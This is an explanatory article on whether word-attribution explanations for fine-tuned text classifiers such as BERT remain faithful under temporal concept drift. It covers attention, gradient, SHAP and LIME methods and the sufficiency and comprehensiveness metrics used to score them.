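# Faithfulness of word-level explanations for text classifiers when test data come from a later period

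## Word-level explanations and text that changes over time

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a restaurant review "positive" or "negative", or a social-media post "rumour" or "non-rumour". Developers commonly build one by fine-tuning a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. They add a small output layer and adjust the model's weights on examples that people have labelled. The classifier returns a label without a reason, and many methods try to explain the label by scoring how much each word contributed to it. Researchers have mostly checked these scores on text from the same years as the training examples. A classifier in use receives text from later years, with new words, new topics and old words in new senses, and the scores may describe its behaviour less accurately on that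 text.

### From a review to a rationale

Take the review "The noodles were delicious and the room was pretty too", which has ten words. The classifier converts them into a vector h, a list of numbers that represents the whole review. For a classifier with two labels the remaining step is a logistic regression on that vector, which Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, writes in essentially this form:

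p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the text, y is the label (1 for positive), and w and b are weights learned during fine-tuning, usually together with the weights that produce h. If w · h + b is 2.94, σ converts it to a predicted probability of 0.95 that the review is positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

The network could have arrived at 0.95 in many different ways. A feature attribution method gives each input token a score for its contribution to the prediction. (A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit; in this review, every word can count as one token.) Suppose the method gives "delicious" the highest score, "pretty" the next highest, and the other eight words scores near zero. The rationale is the subset of tokens offered as the explanation. If we keep the top 20% of tokens, the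 rationale is "delicious" and "pretty". An explanation like this is post-hoc when the method computes it for an already trained model without changing the model.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Most people would accept "delicious" and "pretty" as the reasons for a positive label, whether or not the classifier used those words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. They wanted researchers to define and test faithfulness separately. They also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since a single counter-example is enough to show that almost any method is not perfectly faithful, and what matters in practice is how faithful a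 method is.

In the noodle review example, suppose many of the training reviews were of one popular noodle bar and nearly all of those were positive, so the classifier relies on the word "noodles". It labels the review correctly. The rationale "delicious, pretty" is then plausible but unfaithful because it omits "noodles", and it hides a defect that will matter once the data include reviews of a bad noodle bar.

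Now suppose the training reviews were full of "too salty", "too loud" and "too slow", and the classifier learned to treat "too" as a sign of complaint. It wrongly labels the same review negative. The rationale "too" looks silly to a reader, but it is faithful, and it is the explanation a developer needs to find the fault. Under Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful explanation accurately describes the model's decision-making, whether or not it gives correct grounds for the task. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge plausibility by how well the steps fit their prior knowledge, whether or not the model is right.

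Researchers cannot directly check an explanation against what the model used. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they assess faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, so conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The usual proxy for word scores is to delete the highest-scoring words, or keep only those words, and measure how much the predicted probability changes.

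### What can change between two periods

Let P_t(x, y) be the probability, at time t, of meeting the text x with the correct label y. Temporal concept drift has occurred when this joint distribution differs after some interval w, or P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(x, y), as Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, define it. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

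P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

These factors give the usual kinds of drift their names.

A change in P(x) is a change in the texts themselves. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "covidiot", a word absent from the training data of any classifier trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. If the relation between text and label stays the same, the change is called covariate shift.

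Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the balance of the labels. For example, restaurant reviews might be 80% positive in one period and 50% positive in another, perhaps because prices have risen, while happy and unhappy customers each write as they did before.

A change in P(y | x) means that the same text should now get a different label. For example, the British word "gammon" used to refer to ham and has become a political insult, so the same post containing little else can go from harmless to abusive. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) use the word in *Hatevolution* to illustrate changes in hate speech, and note that its topic and polarity shifted along with its meaning. Many authors call a change in P(y | x) real drift, and some reserve the term "concept drift" for it. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change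 in the joint distribution, and notes that a growing number of publications do the same. Work on text generally does too.

These kinds of change seldom occur alone. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out that the distributions are linked, so a change in one forces a change in at least one other. Class balance is the least obvious case. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y | x) can change even when P(x | y) does not. Suppose "pretty" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones in both periods. If 80% of reviews are positive in the earlier period, a review containing "pretty" is positive with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.02), or 92%. If only half are positive in the later period, the probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. The word has become weaker evidence of a positive review even though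 people use it the same way. A classifier trained in the earlier period and not updated will still treat it as strong evidence, and a faithful explanation will still give it a high score.

Real corpora mix several kinds of drift. Chalkidis and Søgaard attributed drift in legal text mainly to changes in the distribution of labels. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) disagreed in *ChronosLex*, and measured how much the vocabulary of legal documents under a given label had changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they become more different. On European Union legislation with 21 broad subject labels, the divergence from the test documents was 0.379 for the older part of the training data and 0.288 for the recent part. The wording within labels therefore changes over time, and correcting only for class balance would miss this change.

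### Random and chronological splits

To estimate how well a classifier works, researchers hold back part of their labelled data as a test set. In a random split, examples are assigned to training or test at random, so both sets cover the same time span and the test set is a same-period test set. In a chronological split, the oldest examples go into training and the newest into the test set, which makes it a later-period test set. A random split estimates how well the classifier would do on more text like its training text, but anyone about to deploy the classifier would rather know how well it will do on future text.

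Scores can be much lower with chronological splits than with random ones. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) re-examined four well-known collections of social-media posts for detecting rumours, three in English and one in Chinese, for which recent work had relied on random splits. They sorted the posts by date, trained on the earliest 70%, used the next 10% for tuning and tested on the latest 20%. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every label equal weight. On the collection called Twitter 15, BERT scored 87.9 with random splits and 52.9 with the chronological one, hardly better than random guessing. On PHEME, a larger collection of posts about breaking news, its score fell from 84.8 to 73.7.

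In Twitter 15, the class balance also changed, with rumours making up 55% of the chronological training set but 35% of the test set. The researchers therefore built another version that kept the balance constant by sorting rumours and non-rumours by date separately. BERT scored 52.8 on this version, so the change in class balance was evidently not the problem.

Copied posts are a more likely explanation for the higher accuracy on random splits. People repost the same sentence with a word altered, and a random split puts copies in both the training and test data. In one count, 35 of the 149 randomly chosen test posts in Twitter 15 were near-duplicates of a training post, and BERT classified all 35 correctly; the chronological test set of 148 posts contained only three near-duplicates. But with those 35 removed from the published counts, BERT still classified 102 of the remaining 114 posts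 correctly (89%), compared with 57% of the whole chronological test set. Posts about the same event in different words probably account for much of the remaining gap, since most rumours on a topic appeared within a very short time and a random split lets the classifier train on events that are also in the test data.

Results for attitudes to vaccination were more mixed. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared random and chronological splits on five collections of tweets labelled by stance, for instance in favour, against or neutral. On one English collection, BERT's macro F1 was 79.2 under random splits but 63.3 under the chronological split. On the other two English collections it lost about two points, and a multilingual version of BERT lost nothing on a collection in French, German and Italian. Elapsed time does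 not explain the pattern, since the collection with the large drop covers two months at the end of 2020, while one of those with a small drop runs from November 2020 to April 2022. Accuracy on the two-month collection fell only from 79.4 to 74.5, which suggests that most of the decline was on the rarer labels. Some individual errors had an obvious cause. For example, a tweet complaining about "vaccine passes" was classified correctly under random splits but incorrectly under the chronological split, whose training data contained no examples of the topic.

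### Newer models and later text

The age of the training data can still affect accuracy in models larger than BERT, which dates from 2018. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to sort reports of software vulnerabilities by type of cause. The model has about eight billion weights and far more prior knowledge of language than BERT. They trained it on a fixed number of labelled examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from the most recent year only. The recent examples gave higher accuracy on the following year in every comparison, by an average of 2.63 percentage points.

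Losses on ordinary customer reviews are similar. In *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, Liu, Han and Huang (2025) divided Trustpilot reviews into four periods with equal sample sizes and compared classifiers trained on an earlier period with classifiers trained on the test period. For English, French and Danish reviews, training on the earliest period and testing on the latest lowered performance by more than 3%, and the loss was usually smaller when the periods were closer together.

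A score that varies with the date of the text is weaker evidence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 language models to detect hate speech in Reddit posts, year by year, and GPT-4o's F1 on the hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. But GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so none of these posts came after its training. The posts may simply have become harder to classify. The direction of the change can also differ between tasks. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model from OpenAI, did worse on newer material when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about the news.

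However, Hartley concluded that language models fine-tuned to recognise newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy were robust to linguistic drift. To check the results from his random split, he also trained and tuned on articles from 1900 to 2005 and tested on those from 2006 to 2012. A century of newspapers is an unusually varied training set, though, and seven more years may add little that is new, so his conclusion may not apply to a classifier trained on two months of tweets.

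### The question for explanations

None of these experiments evaluated explanations, and a fall in accuracy does not show whether explanations became less faithful. The classifier that treats "too" as a sign of a complaint may make that mistake more often on later reviews, but a method that identifies "too" as the reason each time is as faithful as before. Faithfulness could also fall while accuracy holds steady, if the classifier still labels later reviews correctly but combines unfamiliar words in ways that the attribution method approximates badly.

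Developers train a classifier on reviews up to some date and freeze its weights, so the model stays fixed while its inputs change. For each later review, the attribution method computes a new explanation of the classifier's prediction. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues studied eight attribution methods to see whether a method that explains the classifier well on old reviews still does so on new ones.

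Testing whether faithfulness changes over time requires one model and at least two test sets, one from the training period and one from after it. The rumour and vaccine experiments used different training data, and hence a different classifier, for each kind of split. That is acceptable for comparing accuracy, but in a test of faithfulness it would confuse a change in the text with a change in the classifier being explained. Santosh and colleagues warn that a single cut-off date can mislead when an event such as Brexit or a pandemic falls mainly on one side of it, and they recommend testing at several dates.

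Organisations often retrain a classifier once its accuracy has dropped. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) uses records of card transactions to study whether explanations from the old version fit the decisions of the new one. This problem differs from explaining a frozen classifier's decisions on later text, where the explanations are new and only the text has changed. An attribution method could do well on either problem and badly on the other.

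## How attention, gradient and perturbation methods score words

The eight attribution methods that Zhao and colleagues applied to BERT classifiers use different information from the model. Attention and scaled attention start from attention weights, which the network computes to set how much of each token's vector it uses. Five others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, or compare the network's internal values for two inputs. LIME uses only the output probabilities for copies of the text with words removed. It is the only one of the eight that works purely by perturbing the input, so the 2022 results for perturbation methods come from LIME alone.

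| Method | What it reads from the model | What it compares the text with |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (α) | Attention weights | Nothing |
| Scaled attention (α∇α) | Attention weights and their gradients | Very small changes in the weights |
| InputXGrad (x∇x) | Gradients at the text itself | Very small changes in the token vectors |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a path | A zero vector for every token |
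| DeepLift | Internal values for two inputs | A zero vector for every token |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients at random points on many paths | A set of reference inputs |
| DeepLiftSHAP | Internal values for many pairs of inputs | A set of reference inputs |
| LIME | Output probabilities | Copies of the text with words deleted |

### Attention weights and their gradients

A classifier with an attention layer first turns each token into a vector h_i, which usually also reflects the surrounding words. It then computes a weight for each vector. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied this form:

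u_i = tanh(W_a h_i + b_a)

α_i = exp(u_i · c) / Σ_j exp(u_j · c)

The network learns W_a, b_a and c during training. The weights α_i are positive and sum to 1. The sum of α_i h_i over all tokens is the vector h for the whole text, and the final layer turns h into a prediction. The attention method uses α_i as the score of token i.

A weight does not show what the network does with the vector it multiplies. Take the text "noodles were delicious" and a final layer that computes w · h, leaving out the constant b. Each token then adds α_i (w · h_i) to the result. Suppose the numbers are these:

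| Token | Attention α_i | Effect of its vector, w · h_i | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| noodles | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| were | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| delicious | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.20 |

Attention ranks "were" first, although that word contributes least to the total of 1.50. Removing "were" and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 raises the total to 2.80, while removing "delicious" instead lowers it to 0.43.

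Scaled attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output ŷ with respect to that weight. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, give the two factors:

score_i = α_i · ∂ŷ/∂α_i

In the example, the gradient of w · h with respect to α_i is w · h_i, so the scaled score equals the contribution in the last column, and "delicious" ranks first. In a network with more layers after the attention, the gradient is accurate only for small changes in the attention weight, so the score approximates the contribution.

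BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights in each, and every set links each token to every other token. Anyone who explains a prediction with attention has to choose which of these weights to use.

### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested these conditions mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so each token's vector can contain information from the whole text.

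"Attention is not Explanation" measures how well attention agrees with other word scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the mean τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.3 between attention and the effect of removing each word in turn. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.08 for one label and 0.13 for the other. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was at least 0.65 on every classification dataset.

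For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output. Changing the attention did change the prediction in some cases, notably for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the label.

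Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them. The trained network might never produce the substitute weights for any text, so they might reveal little about how it works. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the substitutes might be unlikely under the trained attention layer. They had also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, so a low correlation between attention and gradients does not by itself show that attention is at fault.

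Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while using attention as different as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the resulting attention did not perform as reliably as ordinary learned attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises this test too. The second model has to reproduce the first one's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. If its attention still differs, the difference may reflect another legitimate reason for the same label.

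Later attempts gave mixed results. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) obtained very different attention in two ways. Starting from a trained model's parameters caused a large drop in accuracy, but training a new model did not. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) produced adversarial models for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even a successful second model would prove only that good predictions are compatible with several patterns of attention, and the first model's attention weights might still describe that model accurately.

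Serrano and Smith's test avoids this problem because each comparison uses a single trained model. They removed vectors at the attention layer in order of importance, rescaled the remaining weights, and counted how many removals it took to change the predicted label. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model whose vectors reflected neighbouring words, the texts where ranking by gradient alone changed the label sooner outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

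Scaling attention by the gradient therefore addresses the objection that a large weight can fall on a vector with little effect on the prediction. It does not help when a vector mixes information from several words. If the vector at "were" has absorbed information from "delicious", scaled attention can correctly score that vector highly and still highlight the wrong word. Serrano and Smith found that far fewer removals were needed when each vector reflected only its own word, and that attention then did about as well as gradients or better. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports a similar improvement after training recurrent networks to keep their vectors distinct.

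Information can also bypass the attention weights. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that a recurrent network with attention has other routes from input to output, such as its memory cell. BERT does too, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a more recent example of the limits of attention, from language models told not to use a particular word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as a direct measure of the information the model uses.

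Unfamiliar words are the most obvious way for later text to affect attention scores. BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces, so "covidiot" becomes several tokens. The word's attention may then be spread over its pieces so that none reaches the top 20%, even if the whole word decides the label. The attention layer may also give a high weight to a combination of pieces that never appeared in training, although the resulting vector has little effect on the output. Scaled attention should correct this misplaced weight, because the weight's gradient would be small, but it would not rejoin the pieces.

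### Gradients at one point and along a path

The network starts from an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. InputXGrad multiplies each of these numbers by the gradient of the output F for the predicted class. Adding the products gives one score per token:

score_i = Σ_d x_{i,d} · ∂F/∂x_{i,d}

Here d indexes the dimensions of token i's embedding. InputXGrad is exact for a linear model, because each score is a weight times an input and the scores add up to the output, apart from a constant. In a neural network, the gradient can change as the input moves from "word absent" to "word present", but InputXGrad uses only the gradient with the word present.

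A toy model of complaints shows the consequence. Its input is the two-word text "too loud". Let t be the scale of the embedding of "too", from 0 for a zero vector to 1 for the full embedding, let l be the same for "loud", and let the complaint score be

F(t, l) = t · l²

F is 1 when both words are present and 0 when either is missing. The gradients are l² for "too" and 2tl for "loud", so at t = l = 1 InputXGrad gives "too" a score of 1 and "loud" a score of 2. These scores add up to 3, although the output is 1.

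Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂x_i ds

For the toy model with a zero reference, the values of both words rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "too" is s², which averages 1/3, and the gradient for "loud" is 2s², which averages 2/3. The scores now add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value when a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, as is done in practice.

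For text, the usual reference input replaces each token's embedding with a zero vector. No real text produces such an input. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word.

Averaging along a path also helps when several words each provide enough evidence on their own. Suppose a classifier's praise score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the scales of "delicious" and "superb". When both words are present, slightly shrinking either one doesn't change the praise score, so both gradients are zero and InputXGrad gives both words 0. Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.5, because the praise score rises during the first half of the path.

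### DeepLift

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, handled the same problem without a path. DeepLift runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and records how much each internal unit differs between the two. It then distributes the difference in the output Δt over the inputs, so that the contributions C satisfy

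Σ_i C(Δx_i, Δt) = Δt

To do this, it passes multipliers backwards through the network. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in the input, which makes it a gradient over a large step. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the layer's weights. For a function of one input, the main rule, Rescale, divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. Multiplying the multipliers along each route through the network and adding the products gives the multiplier for the whole network.

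The praise score is a simple case. A network can compute min(1, a + b) in three steps:

z = 1 − a − b, then h = max(0, z), then y = 1 − h

For the reference a = b = 0, z and h are both 1. For the text with both words, z is −1 and h is 0. Between the two, z changes by −2 and h by −1, so the multiplier from z to h is 0.5. The multiplier from each word to z is −1, and the one from h to y is −1. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, so each word gets a contribution of 0.5, whereas the ordinary gradient gave 0.

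Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLift scores can differ between two networks that give identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on the intermediate steps. DeepLift therefore violates implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists among the common axioms for attribution. DeepLift's original rules also cover only linear layers and functions of one input. BERT multiplies attention weights by vectors that also depend on the text, so applying DeepLift to BERT requires another rule for products.

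The two groups also disagreed over how to score two inputs that interact. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero reference, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift's Rescale rule both assign all the credit to x₁. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, and designed the RevealCancel rule, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the preference between the two answers was somewhat subjective. A network's output does not determine how to share credit for an interaction, so two methods can score the same word differently without either being miscalculated.

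For a frozen classifier, the zero reference and the output it produces stay the same from year to year, so they cannot change the scores on their own, but the gradients could. Training constrains the network's gradients much less where there were few training reviews. Later reviews with new combinations of words may fall in such regions, where the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word. If so, InputXGrad would lose more faithfulness than Integrated Gradients or DeepLift. However, the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the zero vector passes through inputs unlike real text in every period, so the method may already be unreliable on old reviews and decline less on later ones. InputXGrad could even become more faithful on later reviews if fewer of them contain redundant evidence, such as "delicious" and "superb" together.

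### SHAP and the choice of references

GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP replace the single zero reference with a set of reference inputs. Their names come from SHAP, the framework of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which borrows a rule for dividing winnings among players from game theory. The Shapley value of word i is the average change in the output when we add the word to a subset S of the other words:

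φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of words, and the factorials weight the terms so that the sum is an average over all the orders in which we could add the words. In the complaint model, whichever word comes first adds 0 and whichever comes second adds 1, so each word's Shapley value is 1/2.

A classifier needs some input in place of the missing words. SHAP averages the classifier's output over what those words might have been. In practice, the gaps are usually filled from reference data as if words occurred independently of one another. Because they don't, the filled-in texts can be very odd. The number of subsets also doubles with each added word, so programs use approximations.

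DeepLiftSHAP computes DeepLift scores against each reference and averages them. The scores then add up to the difference between the output for the text and the average output for the references, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. GradientSHAP picks a random reference x′ and a random point on the line from it to the text, takes the gradient there, and repeats:

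GradientSHAP_i = average over x′ and s of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂x_i

This method is Integrated Gradients averaged over many references, with random points instead of regular steps. It does not always produce the Shapley value. With a zero vector as the only reference and enough random points, it would give the two words in the complaint model scores of 1/3 and 2/3, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each.

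The reference set is a direct way for the date of a text to enter the calculation. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is

φ_i = w_i (x_i − E[x_i])

where E[x_i] is the average of that input over the reference data. Suppose a linear classifier of complaints gives the presence of "delivery" a weight of 2 and the presence of "late" a weight of 1.5, and a review contains both. If 10% of the reference reviews mention "delivery" and 5% mention "late", the scores are 1.8 and 1.43, and "delivery" ranks first. If later reference reviews mention "delivery" half the time and "late" as often as before, the scores are 1.0 and 1.43, and "late" ranks first. The classifier and the review have not changed.

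This follows from the formula for a linear model, but the size of the effect in BERT is an open question. If a researcher draws new references from each test period, both the reviews and what they are compared with change. Keeping the old references avoids this, but another hypothesis is that the important words would then stand out less, because later reviews may differ from the old references in so many ways.

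### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without access to its internal values. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, obtains the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. With an intercept b, the linear model is

g(z) = b + Σ_i w_i z_i

where z_i is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if not. LIME chooses the weights to minimise

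Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, D is the distance between the copy and the full text, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects at most K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. It then fits weights for those words, and the weight w_i is the score of word i. A word that occurs twice gets one score because LIME records which words are present and ignores their positions.

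Keeping or removing each word of "too loud" gives four copies: "too loud", "too", "loud" and an empty text. The complaint model outputs 1 for "too loud" and 0 for the other three. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each word a score of 1/2. If the fit assigns weights of 1 to "too loud", 1/2 to each one-word copy and 1/4 to the empty text, each word's score is 2/3.

| Method | "too" | "loud" | Sum of word scores |
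|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| LIME, all copies equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, nearer copies count more | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

LIME scores the two words equally because it either keeps a word or deletes it, and l² equals l when l is 0 or 1. The gradient methods depend on the slope between those values, which is twice as steep for "loud" as for "too". Both descriptions of the model are correct, but a test that deletes whole words would score the two words as equally important.

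The weight given to nearby copies also affects how LIME handles redundant evidence. For the praise score min(1, a + b), "delicious" and "superb" each score 1/2 if all copies are weighted equally, but both scores approach 0 if almost all the weight goes to the full text and the copies with one word missing. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised LIME more generally because its neighbourhood is not guaranteed to extend beyond a flat part of the function.

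*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random sampling adds uncertainty, so two runs on the same review can produce different scores. The scores also depend on which output LIME fits. It normally fits probabilities, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting the logit, the number that the classifier converts into a probability. A linear model suits the logit better because both can take any value, but the scores then describe changes further removed from the final decision. If a classifier becomes less certain on later text, scores based on probabilities could change even if the words' effects on the logit stay the same.

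Later text could also change the neighbourhood itself, because the copies of a later review contain its new words and topics, with gaps added, and so may lie even further from the training data than the review does. The classifier's output may vary more erratically over such copies, which would make a linear model fit them less well. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the quality of LIME's fit can be estimated from the sampled copies, so a researcher could test this by comparing the fit across periods. If reviews grow longer over the years and the number of samples stays the same, LIME's scores may also become noisier even if the language has hardly changed, because longer reviews have far more possible copies. A review with ten different words has 1,024, and one with a hundred has about 10³⁰.

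## Scoring faithfulness by deleting words, and the rise in scores on other domains

Researchers commonly report the results of deleting words as two scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both can rise when a classifier is tested on text from an unfamiliar source, even for explanations chosen at random.

### Keeping or removing the rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both scores for a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label when it reads the full text x. Let p(R) be the probability of the same label when it reads only the rationale R, and p(x∖R) the probability when it reads everything except R. The original definitions are

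sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

Suppose the classifier labels "The noodles were delicious and the room was pretty too" positive with probability 0.95, and the rationale is "delicious" and "pretty". If the probability falls to 0.80 when only "delicious pretty" is kept, sufficiency is the drop of 0.15. If it falls to 0.55 when those words are deleted, leaving "The noodles were and the room was too", comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. By these definitions, a faithful rationale has low sufficiency, because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens without it.

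Neither score uses the correct label, so a researcher can compute both on later text that nobody has labelled.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree when a text contains redundant evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which people had marked as the rationale. The marked attack was perfectly sufficient, because the classifier kept its full confidence when given that attack alone. But it had very low comprehensiveness, because removing it left the other attack in place and lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001.

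A rationale that contains the whole text would get perfect marks on both scores, so methods have to be compared at the same rationale length. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human rationales in a dataset or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also scored randomly ordered tokens and averaged the results over ten runs, because the scores depend on the model as well as the explanation.

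Their results show why a score means little unless it is compared with the score for random tokens. On film reviews, removing the tokens with the highest attention lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.058 for random tokens. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the drops were 0.037 and 0.034, so attention was barely better than random selection. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

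### Allowing for the prediction from an empty text

A classifier gives some probability to each label even when the input is empty. Carton and colleagues found one that labelled an empty Wikipedia comment as free of personal attacks. An empty rationale therefore looked almost perfectly sufficient for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", although it explained nothing.

They revised the scores to take this into account. They reversed sufficiency so that higher is better, and replaced negative differences with zero:

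Suff = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

Comp = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

They then measured how much confidence the classifier loses when it loses the whole text. With p(0) for the probability of the same label on an empty input, this null difference is

N = max(0, p(x) − p(0))

and the normalised scores are

NormSuff = (Suff − (1 − N)) / N

NormComp = Comp / N

Normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness are both limited to the range from 0 to 1. When the probabilities for the shortened texts lie between p(0) and p(x), normalised sufficiency is the share of the null difference that the rationale restores on its own, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the rationale is removed.

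For the noodle review, suppose the empty input gets 0.35. The null difference is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is (0.80 − 0.35) / 0.60 = 0.75, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The table compares these results with those for a later review, about which the classifier is less confident.

| | Earlier review | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.95 | 0.70 |
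| Rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rationale removed | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Empty input | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness before normalising | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Removing the rationale lowers the classifier's confidence by less on the later review, 0.25 instead of 0.40, but the normalised score rises because the null difference has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.35. Normalised sufficiency falls. A change in the classifier's confidence can therefore raise one score and lower the other even when the method picks out words equally well.

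According to Carton and colleagues, the null difference depends on the balance of labels in the data, the model's built-in preference for some labels, and its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A frozen classifier gives the same prediction for an empty input in every period, but the mix of labels it predicts may change. In the example, an empty input gets 0.35 for positive and 0.65 for negative. A positive prediction made with 0.95 confidence therefore has a null difference of 0.60, while an equally confident negative one has 0.30. If removing the rationale lowers confidence by 0.20 in both cases, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.33 for the positive review and 0.67 for the negative one. An increase in negative reviews in a later period could therefore raise the average score by itself.

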